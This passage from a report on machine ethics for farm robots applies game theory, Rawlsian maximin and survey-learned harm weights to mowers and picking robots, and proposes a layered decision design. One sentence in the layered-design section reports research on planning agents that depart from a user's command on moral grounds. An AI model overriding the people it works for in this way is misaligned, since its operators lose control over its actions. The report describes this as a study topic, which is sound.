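If the delays became serious, the farm could change the payoffs without threatening anyone. *Predictive Scheduling of Collaborative Mobile Robots for Improved Crop-transport Logistics* (2021) describes robots that bring strawberry pickers empty trays and take away full ones. Suppose one of these robots stops for anyone who steps out but drives on if the picker stands back. If a picker who held it up for ten seconds then had to wait more than ten extra seconds for trays, standing back would be the picker's best choice. In practice, much of the delay would probably fall on other pickers, which would weaken the incentive.

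That paper treats the work as a scheduling problem and models picker and robot as two linked sets of states, such as picking or carrying a tray, with rules for moving between them. *Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) also covers robots that carry fruit for strawberry pickers, and notes that the work must be safe for the people involved. Neither uses game theory to make a moral choice, and there seems to be no published game model of human-robot farm work that does. It is less clear whether one exists for spraying.

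### When people can't tell which machines will stop

Most farms will probably run old and new machines side by side for years, and a worker may not know which of them will stop. Yoo's main model represents this kind of uncertainty on roads as a Bayesian game, in which at least one player is unsure of another's payoffs and has to act on probabilities.

A pedestrian crosses illegally in front of an automated vehicle that is one of two types. The first type gives priority to people outside the vehicle and ranks stopping above hitting someone. The second gives priority to its occupants, and its best choice is to keep going whatever the pedestrian does. The pedestrian knows the share p of vehicles that belong to the first type but can't tell the types apart. The pedestrian and the vehicle choose at the same moment whether to go or stop.

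Let a be the pedestrian's payoff from a collision, c the payoff from crossing while the vehicle stops, and e the payoff from waiting. If the first type stops and the second goes, crossing has an expected payoff of p × c + (1 − p) × a. The pedestrian should cross if this is at least e, which means

p ≥ (e − a)/(c − a).

Below this threshold, the only equilibrium is that the pedestrian waits and both types go. At or above it, there is also an equilibrium in which the pedestrian crosses, the first type stops and the second keeps going. Yoo expects local social norms to determine which of the two equilibria occurs.

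With the row-end payoffs, a is −100, c is 0 and e is −1, so a worker should step out only if at least 99% of the machines will stop. With a realistic harm weight for a person, the threshold would be so close to 100% that workers should wait for every machine they can't identify.

It is hard to accept Yoo's claim that the second equilibrium is efficient. When the pedestrian crosses and a vehicle of the second type keeps going, the outcome is the potential collision in the payoff table. At the 99% threshold, this happens in one crossing out of a hundred. Yoo's result is also purely mathematical, and the paper doesn't test it on real pedestrians.

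According to Yoo, a mixture of vehicle types stops people from taking advantage of cautious vehicles, largely because people can't be sure which type they are facing. An employer who used this method on a farm would keep workers unsure whether a machine would stop for them, which seems much worse than losing some time. A distinctive colour on the machines that stop would remove the uncertainty, and the farm could accept the extra delays.

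### Two neighbouring farms

People can also react to each other through the settings they choose for their machines. Suppose two neighbouring farms, A and B, each choose between careful and fast mowing. When a farm mows carefully, the lost time lowers that farm's payoff by 3, but both farms gain a wildlife benefit of 2 because deer and hares cross the boundary. Farm A's payoff is listed first.

| | Farm B mows carefully | Farm B mows fast |
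|---|---|---|
| Farm A mows carefully | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Farm A mows fast | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Farm B mows carefully, Farm A gets 2 from mowing fast and 1 from mowing carefully. If Farm B mows fast, Farm A gets 0 from mowing fast and −1 from mowing carefully. Mowing fast is therefore the best choice for each farm whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, both mow fast and get 0, though each would get 1 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

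A rule requiring every farm to mow carefully would solve the problem if somebody enforced it. So would a payment of more than 1 to each farm that mows carefully, or a fine of more than 1 for mowing fast. None of these measures is needed if careful mowing benefits the farm itself enough. For example, if keeping carcasses out of the fodder were worth another 2 to the farm that did it, each farm would do best to mow carefully.

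Neighbours also meet every year, so the game repeats. Suppose each farm mows carefully until the other mows fast, and then mows fast forever. A farm that breaks the arrangement gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. Careful mowing by both is then an equilibrium if each farm values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. But mowing fast forever is an equilibrium too, and the careful one works only if each farm can see how the other mowed, which a shared log from the mowers could help show.

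A less drastic approach uses a zero-determinant strategy, a rule for playing a repeated two-player game that enforces a linear relationship between the players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Suppose Farm A mows carefully if Farm B did so last year, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to mow carefully. If Farm B is always careful, it gets 1 a year. If Farm B always mows fast, Farm A is careful half the time, and Farm B gets 2 in those years and 0 in the rest, which also averages 1. Farm B's long-run average is 1 under any other pattern too.

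Farm B now does equally well whether it mows fast or carefully, but if it always mows fast, Farm A ends up with −0.5 a year. If Farm A forgave fast mowing only 30% of the time, Farm B would average 0.6 by always mowing fast and would do better by mowing carefully. A strategy that controls the other side's payoff can therefore be unfair to the side that uses it.

Chen, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Research on Robot Ethical Dilemma Decision-Making Mechanisms Based on Zero Determinant Strategy*, apply zero-determinant strategies to rescue robots. After the robot generates rough routes, a large language model, used as a "digital expert", assesses the ethical values at stake and turns them into weights. Zero-determinant strategies then constrain which task the robot chooses, and the planner refines the route. In simulations, the mechanism reduced energy use and risk without lowering the rescue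 success rate.

A lower energy bill doesn't show that the robot made the right moral choices, however. The moral content comes from the language model's weights, and the strategy only keeps the robot's choices consistent with them. This calls for caution, because in HarvestBench one item in the briefing greatly changed how many animals most of the language models killed. A zero-determinant strategy could make sense between neighbours who mow every year, but it makes much less sense between a mower and a fawn, because the fawn doesn't choose its actions in response to what the mower did last time.

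### Mandatory or personal settings?

A similar dilemma is the basis of a well-known argument about self-driving cars. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović compares three policies for crashes in which somebody will die. With personal ethics settings, passengers choose whom their car protects. With mandatory settings, the state chooses one policy for all cars. With no ethics settings, cars have no program for choosing one human life over another.

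Gogoll and Müller argued in 2017 for mandatory ethics settings in self-driving cars. According to Bracanović's account of their reasoning, some people would at first choose cars that sacrifice the passenger to save more people. When they noticed that selfish owners were taking advantage of them, they would switch to selfish settings too. More people would die as a result, so the government should require every car to "minimize the harm for all people affected".

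To see why this is a prisoner's dilemma, suppose a crash involves one passenger and three pedestrians. The car can save either the passenger or the pedestrians, and you are equally likely to be any of the four people.

| Your car's setting | If other cars minimise harm | If other cars are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | 25% chance that you die | 100% |
| Selfish | 0% | 75% |

A selfish setting cuts your own risk by 25 percentage points whatever the others choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 75% instead of 25%. The argument depends on people being about as likely to be outside a car as inside one. Someone who drives everywhere and never walks could be safer if every car were selfish.

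Bracanović agrees that mandatory settings would lead to the fewest deaths but rejects them because they would treat the person sacrificed merely as a means to save the others, and because the state would take a life-or-death decision away from the individual. They might also cause widespread fear. Bracanović compares them to a "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which doctors kill randomly chosen healthy people and use their organs to save several patients. Most utilitarians would reject the lottery because everyone would live in fear of being chosen.

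The comparison with the lottery is strongest for a bystander whom the car would have missed if it hadn't swerved, and weaker when everyone involved is already in danger. Bracanović also doesn't claim to answer the empirical question of whether mandatory settings would frighten people. People accept the risk of ordinary traffic without much fear, and they might accept a smaller risk too.

Most of these objections don't carry over to mowing. Bracanović writes about choices between human lives, whereas the two farms choose between animals and time. A rule that makes a farmer lose 5 minutes restricts the farmer's freedom, but it doesn't sacrifice the farmer for someone else's benefit. The third policy isn't available either, because a mower without a rule about fawns mows over them, whereas a car without ethics settings still brakes and tries to avoid a crash.

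The dilemma may not apply to farms either. It arises only when careful mowing costs a farm more than that farm gains from it, but less than both farms gain together, and nobody seems to have measured this for real neighbours. People may also cooperate more than the theory assumes. Yoo reports experiments by de Melo and colleagues in which people cooperated more when they programmed a machine in advance than when they acted directly, even when they could reprogram it later. Some farmers might therefore choose careful settings without a rule, though a farmer who loses money every season has more reason to change the settings than a volunteer in an experiment does.

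### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

Game theory can also be used to ask what rule everyone would have agreed to. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed judging social rules by what people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would have. He thought they would choose the maximin rule, which makes the worst-off position as good as possible. Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) turns this into a procedure for cars, as an alternative to the utilitarian solution.

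Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains the steps:

1. List the people affected and the possible actions, and estimate each person's probability of survival under each action.
2. Find the lowest survival probability under each action.
3. Choose the action whose lowest probability is highest.
4. If actions tie, set those lowest values aside and compare the next lowest. If they still tie at the end, choose at random.

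Suppose a car can either brake and hit four pedestrians, who would each survive with probability 0.05, or swerve into a wall, which its passenger would survive with probability 0.01. Anyone the car doesn't endanger survives with probability 0.99. If the car chooses the action with the highest minimum survival probability, it brakes, because the minimum is 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving. The expected number of deaths is 3.81 if it brakes and 1.03 if it swerves. If the 0.05 and the 0.01 were swapped, the car would swerve. A difference of four percentage points, which may be smaller than the error in the estimates, therefore determines whether the expected number of deaths is about one or about four.

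Philosophical Disquisitions reports Leben's reply that any moral rule has counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. That is true, but some rules have more such results than others. The algorithm might also create a perverse incentive to take fewer precautions, because it protects whoever is most likely to die. According to the blog, this problem is overstated because such dilemmas are rare and precautions are useful in every other accident.

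The affected people are called players in the algorithm, but they don't react to each other or to the car. The bargaining happens only in the thought experiment. The algorithm therefore can't predict what workers would do if they learned how a robot behaved, and it is closer to the calculations in the mowing case than to the row-end game.

If the fawn counts as a player in that case, the algorithm always stops the mower. The fawn's survival probability is 0.7 if the mower carries on, 0.94 with a slow pass and 1 if it stops. The algorithm ignores lost time, so the mower would also stop for an object with a one-in-a-million chance of being a fawn. The wet slope is more worrying. Suppose the mower must slide towards either a worker, with a 2% chance of serious injury, or a fawn, with a 90% chance of killing it. If both count as players and serious injury counts like death, the lowest probability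 of escaping harm is 0.98 if the mower slides towards the worker and 0.10 if it slides towards the fawn. The algorithm therefore steers towards the worker, which hardly anyone would accept. Leaving the fawn out as a player avoids this result, but then the algorithm gives it no protection.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues that engineers should judge moral algorithms by how well they solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms. This makes sense for road users, who could all benefit from an agreement. But a fawn, though it has interests, can't agree to a bargain or keep its side of one, so it is hard to see what would count as a fair agreement with it.

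### Unfair equilibria and players who can't bargain

An arrangement can be stable without being fair. If the robot always goes first at the row end and the pickers always wait, neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, even if the same pickers lose ten minutes every day. In the mixed equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on what the other side stands to lose. If the worker stood to lose 10,000 in a collision and the owner still only 100, the robot would go ahead once in 10,000 meetings instead of once in 100, while the worker's behaviour wouldn't change.

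Soni and Fox find that in a version of Sequential Chicken with unequal players, the stronger party, such as a car, becomes less likely to yield to a weaker one and wins more often. The two models have opposite implications for how a heavy machine should treat a person on foot, so a developer can't treat either equilibrium as a moral recommendation and needs a separate reason to protect the person who would be hurt more.

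Spraying can be unfair in another way, because the harm may go in only one direction. Suppose careful spraying costs the upwind farm 3 and saves the downwind farm 4. The upwind farm gets nothing back, so its best choice is to spray carelessly, and it would prefer that even to both farms being careful. Both would be better off if the downwind farm paid the upwind farm between 3 and 4 to spray carefully, but then the farm that suffers the damage would be paying to prevent it. Someone who finds that unjust needs a view about what rights each farm has before the bargaining starts.

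The payoffs, like the harm weights in an expected-harm calculation, have to come from outside game theory. They also have to describe everything the players care about. Conitzer and colleagues, whose work Yoo summarises, argue that standard solutions leave out moral considerations such as loyalty and fairness. The usual game tree also can't represent an action that someone regards as wrong whatever its consequences. Conitzer and colleagues propose adding passive actions to the tree, so that a player always has an ethical option. For a farm robot, waiting would be an obvious passive action.

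Animals adapt to machines, but they don't bargain with them. Most mother deer moved their fawns away after farmers put up black sacks, and a developer can use that response without treating the deer as a player in a game. Deer might also learn that one farm's mowers always stop, and become less wary of mowers that don't. A biologist's observations would be more useful here than calculating an equilibrium, because there is little reason to think a deer chooses its best reply to what a machine does.

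The two-farm game also counts animals only as far as they benefit the farms. If the wildlife benefit to each farm fell from 2 to 1, careful mowing by both would give each −1, and both would be better off mowing fast. Fast mowing would harm the fawns as much as before. A rule requiring careful mowing would then leave both farms worse off, so it would have to be justified by the interests of the animals or of other people who care about them.

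## Can a machine learn moral judgement from people?

Game theory and expected-harm calculations both need numbers that come from outside the method. One obvious source is the people who will live with the machines. In a learned procedure, engineers fit the weights or verdicts to recorded human moral judgements. For example, the developer asks many people what the mower should do in described cases and works out what value their answers imply for a fawn's life, instead of choosing that value directly.

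Most of the studies below are about cars and date from 2017 to 2020, so they are best read as the history of the method. Their models are small by current standards, but many of the problems that arose don't depend on model size.

### From answers to actions

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Collect judgements. People compare pairs of outcomes, ideally a few dozen pairs each. A list of features describes each outcome, such as the number of victims and their ages.
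2. Learn. A program fits a model of each person's preferences to that person's answers.
3. Summarise. The program combines the individual models into one. It does this in advance, because a car has no time to consult a million models in an emergency.
4. Apply. The machine describes its options by the same features, and the combined model picks one.

For the mower, the features could be the chance that a fawn dies and the minutes lost. A respondent might compare making a slow pass with carrying on.

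Learning can replace only part of a moral decision procedure. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, list three things that any program making moral decisions must do: recognise the beings that deserve respect, predict what its actions will cause, and value the consequences. They suggest that machine learning might help with the last of these. A learned weight doesn't help the camera find fawns, and surveying more people can't correct the mower's prediction if its 0.3 should be 0.1.

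### How to recover a weight

Suppose respondents are asked whether a mower should take 5 extra minutes to remove a 10% risk to a fawn, and exactly half say yes. The group is then indifferent between the risk and the delay. If H is the harm weight in minutes, 0.1 × H = 5, so H is 50. With that weight, the mower in the mowing case makes a slow pass.

Answers rarely split so evenly, so researchers fit a curve. The one that Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, describes gives the probability that a person picks one option over another, based on the difference between their values. With values in minutes, it becomes

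share who accept the delay = 1/(1 + e^(−s(pH − C))),

where p is the risk removed, C is the delay and s measures how sharply people respond to a difference of one minute. The program tries many values of H and s and keeps the pair that makes the recorded answers most probable. If H is 50 and s is 0.5, the answers to five questions about a 10% risk should look like this:

| Delay needed to remove the risk | Share who accept it |
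|---|---|
| 1 minute | 88% |
| 3 minutes | 73% |
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 7 minutes | 27% |
| 9 minutes | 12% |

The questions are about minutes and probabilities, so the result can serve as a harm weight, unlike the values that Sütfeld and colleagues fitted to choices between obstacles. The result is also in a unit that a farmer understands.

The survey wouldn't have to be large. If the curve has the right shape and its steepness is known, 400 answers to the 5-minute question would estimate H to within about 4 minutes, with 95% confidence. The harder problems are whom to ask and how to treat disagreement.

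An even split can also mean either that everyone is torn or that half the respondents would give up an hour and the other half nothing. Asking about several delays helps to distinguish these cases. If 60% of people hold firmly to a weight of 3 and 40% to a weight of 100, removing a 10% risk is worth 0.3 minutes to the larger group and 10 minutes to the smaller, so 40% of respondents accept every delay in the table, from 1 minute to 9. A developer who sees acceptance stay flat as the delay grows, instead of falling, shouldn't fit a single weight to the responses.

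### Forty million answers about cars

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest collection of such judgements, about 40 million decisions made on a website by people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, a visitor faced 13 dilemmas and chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including age, sex, social status, the number of lives, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the potential victims were humans or pets.

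The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Younger characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France. By comparison, respondents' age, education, income, sex, politics and religion made little difference. If attitudes to wild animals vary in the same way, a manufacturer that sells one mower in many countries will have to decide whether it should give animals' lives the same weight in all of them.

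The data can't provide a weight for a fawn, however, because the only animals were dogs and cats. Every outcome was also certain, whereas a mower's decisions depend on probabilities. Awad and colleagues call the certainty technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

Noothigattu and colleagues built a working decision system from the website's data, using 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by 23 features and fitted a set of weights for each person. They then averaged the weights, so when deciding, the car only has to add up the weighted features of each option and choose the one with the highest total. They intended the system for cases in which every technical way of avoiding harm has failed and the law doesn't settle the matter.

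To test the averaging, the researchers compared the system's choices with those of a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Averaging therefore usually gives the same result as the simulated vote, but the test did not measure whether the choices were morally right or whether real voters would have made them.

The individual models are also weak because each person answered only about 14 questions on average, too few to determine 23 weights. In a test with simulated voters and ten features, 30 answers per voter were enough to find the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers were enough 92.4% of the time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports that models of whole countries were more accurate on the Moral Machine data than models of individuals.

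A smaller project may be a better pattern for farms. Noothigattu and colleagues describe how some of them applied the same approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, all with a stake in the result. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. A panel of pickers, farmers, vets and neighbours could answer similar questions for a mower.

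In a parallel study of kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient. They used the resulting weights only to break ties between plans that matched the same number of patients, which limits the harm a bad weight can do. It is still unclear whether models can capture such decisions at all, and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) examines this question through a qualitative study of kidney allocation.

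### Virtual driving and neural networks

*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) analysed 4,000 trials in which 189 participants drove a virtual car, a task closer to real driving than clicking on a picture. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, no more than 12 of the 189 drove into the larger group. Most participants also spared children at the expense of adults, and whether a potential victim was standing on the pavement made surprisingly little difference.

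About half of the participants were consistently willing to drive off a virtual cliff to save others. That seems high, and it suggests that people are more willing to sacrifice themselves in a simulator than they would be on a road. Some participants also said afterwards that the car had been too slow to kill anyone. Questions about mowing have a milder version of the same problem, because a respondent who gives up 5 minutes for a fawn doesn't actually lose the mowing time that a farmer would.

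Sivill fitted a statistical model to the same driving data and predicted 82% of choices. It is hard to tell how good that is without a simpler rule for comparison. In the three trials with one adult against a larger group, "spare the larger group" matches 95% of choices with no learning at all. (The model also had to deal with age, kneeling figures and self-sacrifice, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.)

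More broadly, Sivill argues that the result depends on what the modeller assumes beforehand. Sivill adapts a model by Kim and colleagues, which assumes that people's weights form a bell curve around a group average. Two camps with weights of 3 and 100 would badly violate that assumption.

A neural network doesn't need to assume that people's weights follow a bell curve. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, trained one on up to 2,000 simulated participants and tested it on another 1,000. It predicted choices better than the bell-curve model when the weights didn't follow a bell curve. A program had drawn each participant's weights at random and generated the answers from a formula like the one above, so the test showed that a network can learn the formula's behaviour but didn't show that it can learn a real person's morality. Giving the network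 eight answers from a particular participant didn't noticeably improve its predictions about that participant, because it had learned what the group tends to choose and treated everyone as typical.

Language models learn from human writing rather than from answers to set questions. A developer could ask a model the questions about delays and use the same curve to estimate a weight from its answers, but that weight would describe that model under that briefing, not any group of people. In HarvestBench, one item in the briefing determined whether most of the reasoning models spared the animals. A weight that depends so heavily on one line of instructions mainly reflects the choice of whoever wrote the instructions.

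### Learning principles instead of weights

A procedure can also learn rules. Sivill describes GenEth, a general ethical analyser that Anderson and Anderson created with input from ethicists to help codify principles in any field. GenEth uses inductive logic programming, which searches for if-then rules that fit a set of examples.

Here is how such a search might go for the mower. Suppose an ethicist compares a safer, slower action with a riskier, faster one in three cases:

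| Reduction in the fawn's risk | Extra delay | Is the safer action better? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 percentage points | 1 minute | Yes |
| 30 percentage points | 5 minutes | Yes |
| 6 percentage points | 4 minutes | No |

One rule that fits is "choose the safer action if it cuts the risk by at least 20 points". Another is "choose the safer action if it cuts the risk by at least 5 points for each extra minute". The two rules give different answers when the safer action cuts the risk by 10 points and takes one extra minute, so the developer can ask the ethicist about that case and discard the rule that doesn't match the ethicist's answer.

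The result is a sentence that a farmer can read and dispute, which is an advantage over a neural network. The method also needs far fewer answers than a survey. However, everything depends on a few people. If two ethicists disagree about the second case, no rule fits both answers, and the developer has to choose between them or leave the case undecided. Ethicists may also know little about mowing. They might not realise, for example, that 5 minutes matters more when rain is on the way.

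### Combining people who disagree

The mowing case shows how much can depend on Noothigattu and colleagues' third step. Suppose again that 60% of people have a weight of 3 and 40% a weight of 100. The mean weight is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 100 = 41.8. The table gives the expected loss from each action in minutes.

| Action | Weight 3 (60% of people) | Weight 100 (40% of people) | Mean weight, 41.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
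| Carry on | 0.9 | 30 | 12.5 |
| Slow pass | 1.2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Stop | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The majority would have the mower carry on, and the minority would have it stop. A mower that averages their answers makes a slow pass, which is nobody's first choice. If it follows the majority, it carries on.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once a single averaged model exists, all the common voting rules accept the same winner. That doesn't help here, because the averaging has already changed the answer. In a vote among the people themselves, carrying on beats the slow pass by 60 to 40. It also wins under the Borda count, in which each person gives 2 points to their favourite action, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Per hundred people, carrying on gets 120 points, the slow pass 100 and stopping 80. In the Moral Machine data, averaging rarely changed the winner. It could change the winner much more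 often on a question that splits people into camps, as killing wild animals may well do.

The mean looks like the better choice here. The majority rate the slow pass as about a quarter of a minute worse than their favourite action, while the minority rate carrying on as 25 minutes worse than theirs. A majority vote ignores that difference. To use it, though, the developer has to assume that a minute matters equally to everyone. It may not, if the majority are farmers who would lose the time and the minority are visitors who wouldn't.

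Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the minority claimed a weight above about 162 instead of 100, the mean would rise past 66.7 and the mower would stop every time. The majority couldn't cancel this out, because a weight can't sensibly go below zero. The developer could refuse answers above 150, but then the developer's cap partly determines what the mower does. The median weight, which is 3, doesn't change when the minority exaggerates, but it gives the same result as the majority vote.

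*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses averaging mathematically, with a majority and a minority who disagree about some cases. Even when everybody answers honestly, the minority wins less than its proportionate share of the disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups move further apart. When people answer strategically, there may be no stable outcome (a pure equilibrium), but if there is one, the majority wins every dispute. In the mowing example, exaggeration favours the minority instead, so a developer can't assume that either group is safe from strategic answers.

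One response is to divide the decisions between the groups over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* tests voting rules that do this on the Moral Machine data, with models of countries as the voters and 100 rounds of decisions. For the mower, a crude version would be to carry on at 24 of the season's 40 encounters and stop at the other 16. That takes 80 minutes and kills 7.2 fawns on average. Making the slow pass every time takes 40 minutes and kills 2.4, so both groups would prefer it to taking turns. Dividing the decisions makes more sense when the groups care about different things. If one group cares mostly about ground-nesting birds and the other about hares, each could decide in the fields that matter most to it.

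### What farm robots learn from people now

Farm robots already learn from people, but they learn tasks rather than moral judgement. *Leveraging imitation learning in agricultural robotics* (Mahmoudi, Davar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 59 articles on imitation learning, in which a robot acquires a skill from an expert's demonstrations. Its examples include selective harvesting, precision planting, targeted pesticide application and rehanging chickens in poultry plants. These jobs are hard to write down as rules because each pepper or carcass is slightly different. A robot that copies a skilled picker learns how to grip a pepper without bruising it, but not what to do if a wren is nesting in the plant, unless the picker encountered one during the demonstration.

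Some of the same techniques could carry over to moral judgements. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers which goals would explain the expert's actions, which is close to estimating a harm weight from choices. A manufacturer could record when experienced drivers slow down or stop while mowing, and fit a harm weight to that data.

A driver who mows over a fawn has usually not seen it. A program learning from recordings would wrongly infer that the driver puts almost no value on fawns, unless it knew what the driver noticed as well as what a thermal camera could detect. Asking drivers about described cases is probably more reliable, because everyone then has the same information.

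Drivers' habits also reflect human limits such as fatigue. Someone who has been in the cab for 14 hours may stop slowing down for shapes they can't identify. A machine doesn't get tired, so there is no reason for it to copy that habit.

### Is a popular choice a right one?

The most basic objection is that a choice isn't right just because many people make it. In a 2017 commentary on the virtual-reality study by Sütfeld and colleagues, the philosopher Geoff Keeling argues that the researchers either think people's reactions determine what is right, which they need to justify, or have inferred what a car ought to do from what people in fact do, which is invalid. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) similarly argues that engineers who score an algorithm by how closely it matches the Moral Machine answers are using survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues claim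 only that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) notes that a credible decision isn't necessarily ethical.

The Moral Machine results partly support this objection. Measured against an ordinary adult, visitors were less inclined to spare a criminal than a dog. They also tended to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. Germany's ethics commission forbids such distinctions, and few people would want a worker's physical fitness to affect whether a tractor brakes.

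Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have argued about the true principles for centuries, so an approximation that society agrees on is the best available. They also cite a suggestion by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views could be better than relying on any single person, because individual mistakes cancel out. This works when the mistakes point in different directions, but if nearly everyone undervalues partridges because they are less appealing than fawns, the average will too.

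The objection still allows a more modest use of the data. Keeling suggests starting from one of our best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, but neither determines how many minutes of mowing a fawn is worth. The considered answers of several hundred people are probably better evidence for that number than one engineer's guess. The developer can decide on principle which features may count, and use the survey only to set their weights. Others can then see and challenge the choice of features, but the procedure still isn't neutral. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* observes that leaving out race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice, and the same is true of leaving out how appealing an animal looks.

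### Hurried answers

Keeling also objects that drivers in a simulator make snap judgements. People think badly under pressure, whereas a car's designers have time to reflect, so we can expect more from them. This seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a mower, since its manufacturer has months to decide how the mower should respond to something that might be a fawn. A survey about mowing should therefore give people time, tell them what mowing does to animals and what delays cost farmers, and let them change their answers.

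Sivill similarly questions whether visitors to the Moral Machine website, which its creators call a "serious game", took it seriously, and what happened when they got bored halfway through. Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of this noise cancels out, but that depends on how bored people answer. Suppose the true weight is 50 and a fifth of respondents have stopped paying attention. If those people choose at random, half of all respondents still accept the 5-minute delay, and the implied weight stays at 50. If they always click on the option to carry on, the share who accept falls to 40%. Respondents then split evenly at a delay of about 4 minutes, and the implied weight drops to about 40. A careful survey would swap the position of the options and repeat a few questions to catch people who aren't reading them.

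### People and animals missing from the data

Most of the Moral Machine users who filled in the optional survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that visitors chose to take part and don't represent their countries, but say the sample is arguably close to the people who will buy driverless cars first. When they reweighted the American answers to match the national population, the order and direction of all but one of the effects stayed the same.

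Neither reply helps much on a farm. Landowners and contractors buy driverless mowers, but the machines also affect seasonal workers and people who live nearby. Reweighting can increase the influence of the few pickers in a sample, but if only three answered, their opinions would stand for the whole occupation. Questions in the wrong language, or on a website that workers have no time to visit, would miss them altogether. A panel like the one used for food rescue avoids this by inviting each group directly, and public discussion groups could reach others.

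Animals can't answer surveys, so the weight that a survey recovers measures how much people care about a fawn, which may be very different from how much is at stake for the fawn. One remedy is to reserve some of the votes for people who speak on the animals' behalf, such as vets or welfare scientists. Suppose they get 20% of the votes and all give a weight of 100, while the other 80% remains divided as before. The share of votes for a weight of 100 rises from 40% to 52%, so under majority rule the mower switches from carrying on to stopping. Under a rule that uses the mean, the weight rises from 41.8 to about 53, and the mower still makes a slow pass. Because the effect of the reserved votes depends on the voting rule, a developer would have to settle the two together.

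Another remedy is to give animals' interests a minimum weight that no survey result can lower. This protects animals if the public is indifferent to them, but whoever sets the minimum overrules the respondents and has to justify it with an argument about what animals are owed.

### Unfamiliar cases

A learned model is most reliable for cases like those it was trained on. Noothigattu and colleagues' system has features for dogs and cats but none for deer, so it couldn't take a fawn into account. A mowing model trained only on cases involving fawns would have the same problem with a corncrake's nest.

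Familiar features can also take values outside the range surveyed. On the wet slope, a weight of 50 would send the mower at the fawn instead of into the standing crop. But the survey covered only a 10% risk and delays of up to 9 minutes, while this case involves a 90% risk and a loss of four hours. People might refuse to let the mower kill an animal that is almost certainly there, even if they would accept many small risks that add up to the same number of deaths. Or they might think that no animal is worth half a day's work. The curve gives the same definite answer whichever view people hold, and nothing in the calculation shows the developer that this answer rests on no relevant data.

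Cases that the survey didn't cover are easier to deal with on a farm than on a road. The developer can record the range of risks, delays and animals in the survey, have the mower stop and ask whenever a case falls outside that range, and add the new case to the next survey. On the slope, where stopping isn't possible, somebody has to ask people about the choice before the mower gets there.

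## How can the procedures be combined and tested?

A farm machine can use different methods for different parts of a decision. Fixed rules can deal with risks to people, a calculation can weigh harm to animals against working time, and a survey can supply the harm weight for that calculation. A developer can combine the methods in layers, so that each layer deals only with what the previous one left undecided.

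### Three layers

The machine's ordinary planning software first proposes some actions. Then:

1. Fixed rules remove some of them. On a mower, the rules might forbid moving towards anything that could be a person, leaving the mapped field, or turning sharply to avoid an obstacle.
2. A calculation ranks the remaining actions by expected harm.
3. Before the mower takes the best one, the software checks whether the case is doubtful. If the lens is dirty, say, or the object resembles nothing in the test data, the mower stops and asks a person.

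The list of rules should be short. Adding "never risk a fawn's life" would rule out both carrying on and the slow pass, which would leave the calculation nothing to rank and make the mower stop for every warm stone.

The developer also has to decide whether the person who answers in the third layer may overrule the first layer. When one of Deere's tractors has stopped for a human, nobody can overrule the stop remotely. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) studies planning software that goes further by departing from a user's command when the command conflicts with a stated moral principle.

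### The mowing case with a harm weight of 50

In the mowing case the sensors have ruled out a person, so all three actions pass the first layer. The second layer compares their expected losses in minutes, where p is the probability that the object is a fawn and a fawn's death counts as 50 minutes.

| Action | Expected cost | If p = 0.02 | If p = 0.3 | If p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 50p | 1 | 15 | 22.5 |
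| Slow pass | 1 + 10p | 1.2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Stop | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Carrying on is best below 0.025, a slow pass is best between 0.025 and 0.4, and stopping is best above 0.4. If the sensor reports 0.3 when the true figure is 0.45, the mower makes a slow pass when it should stop.

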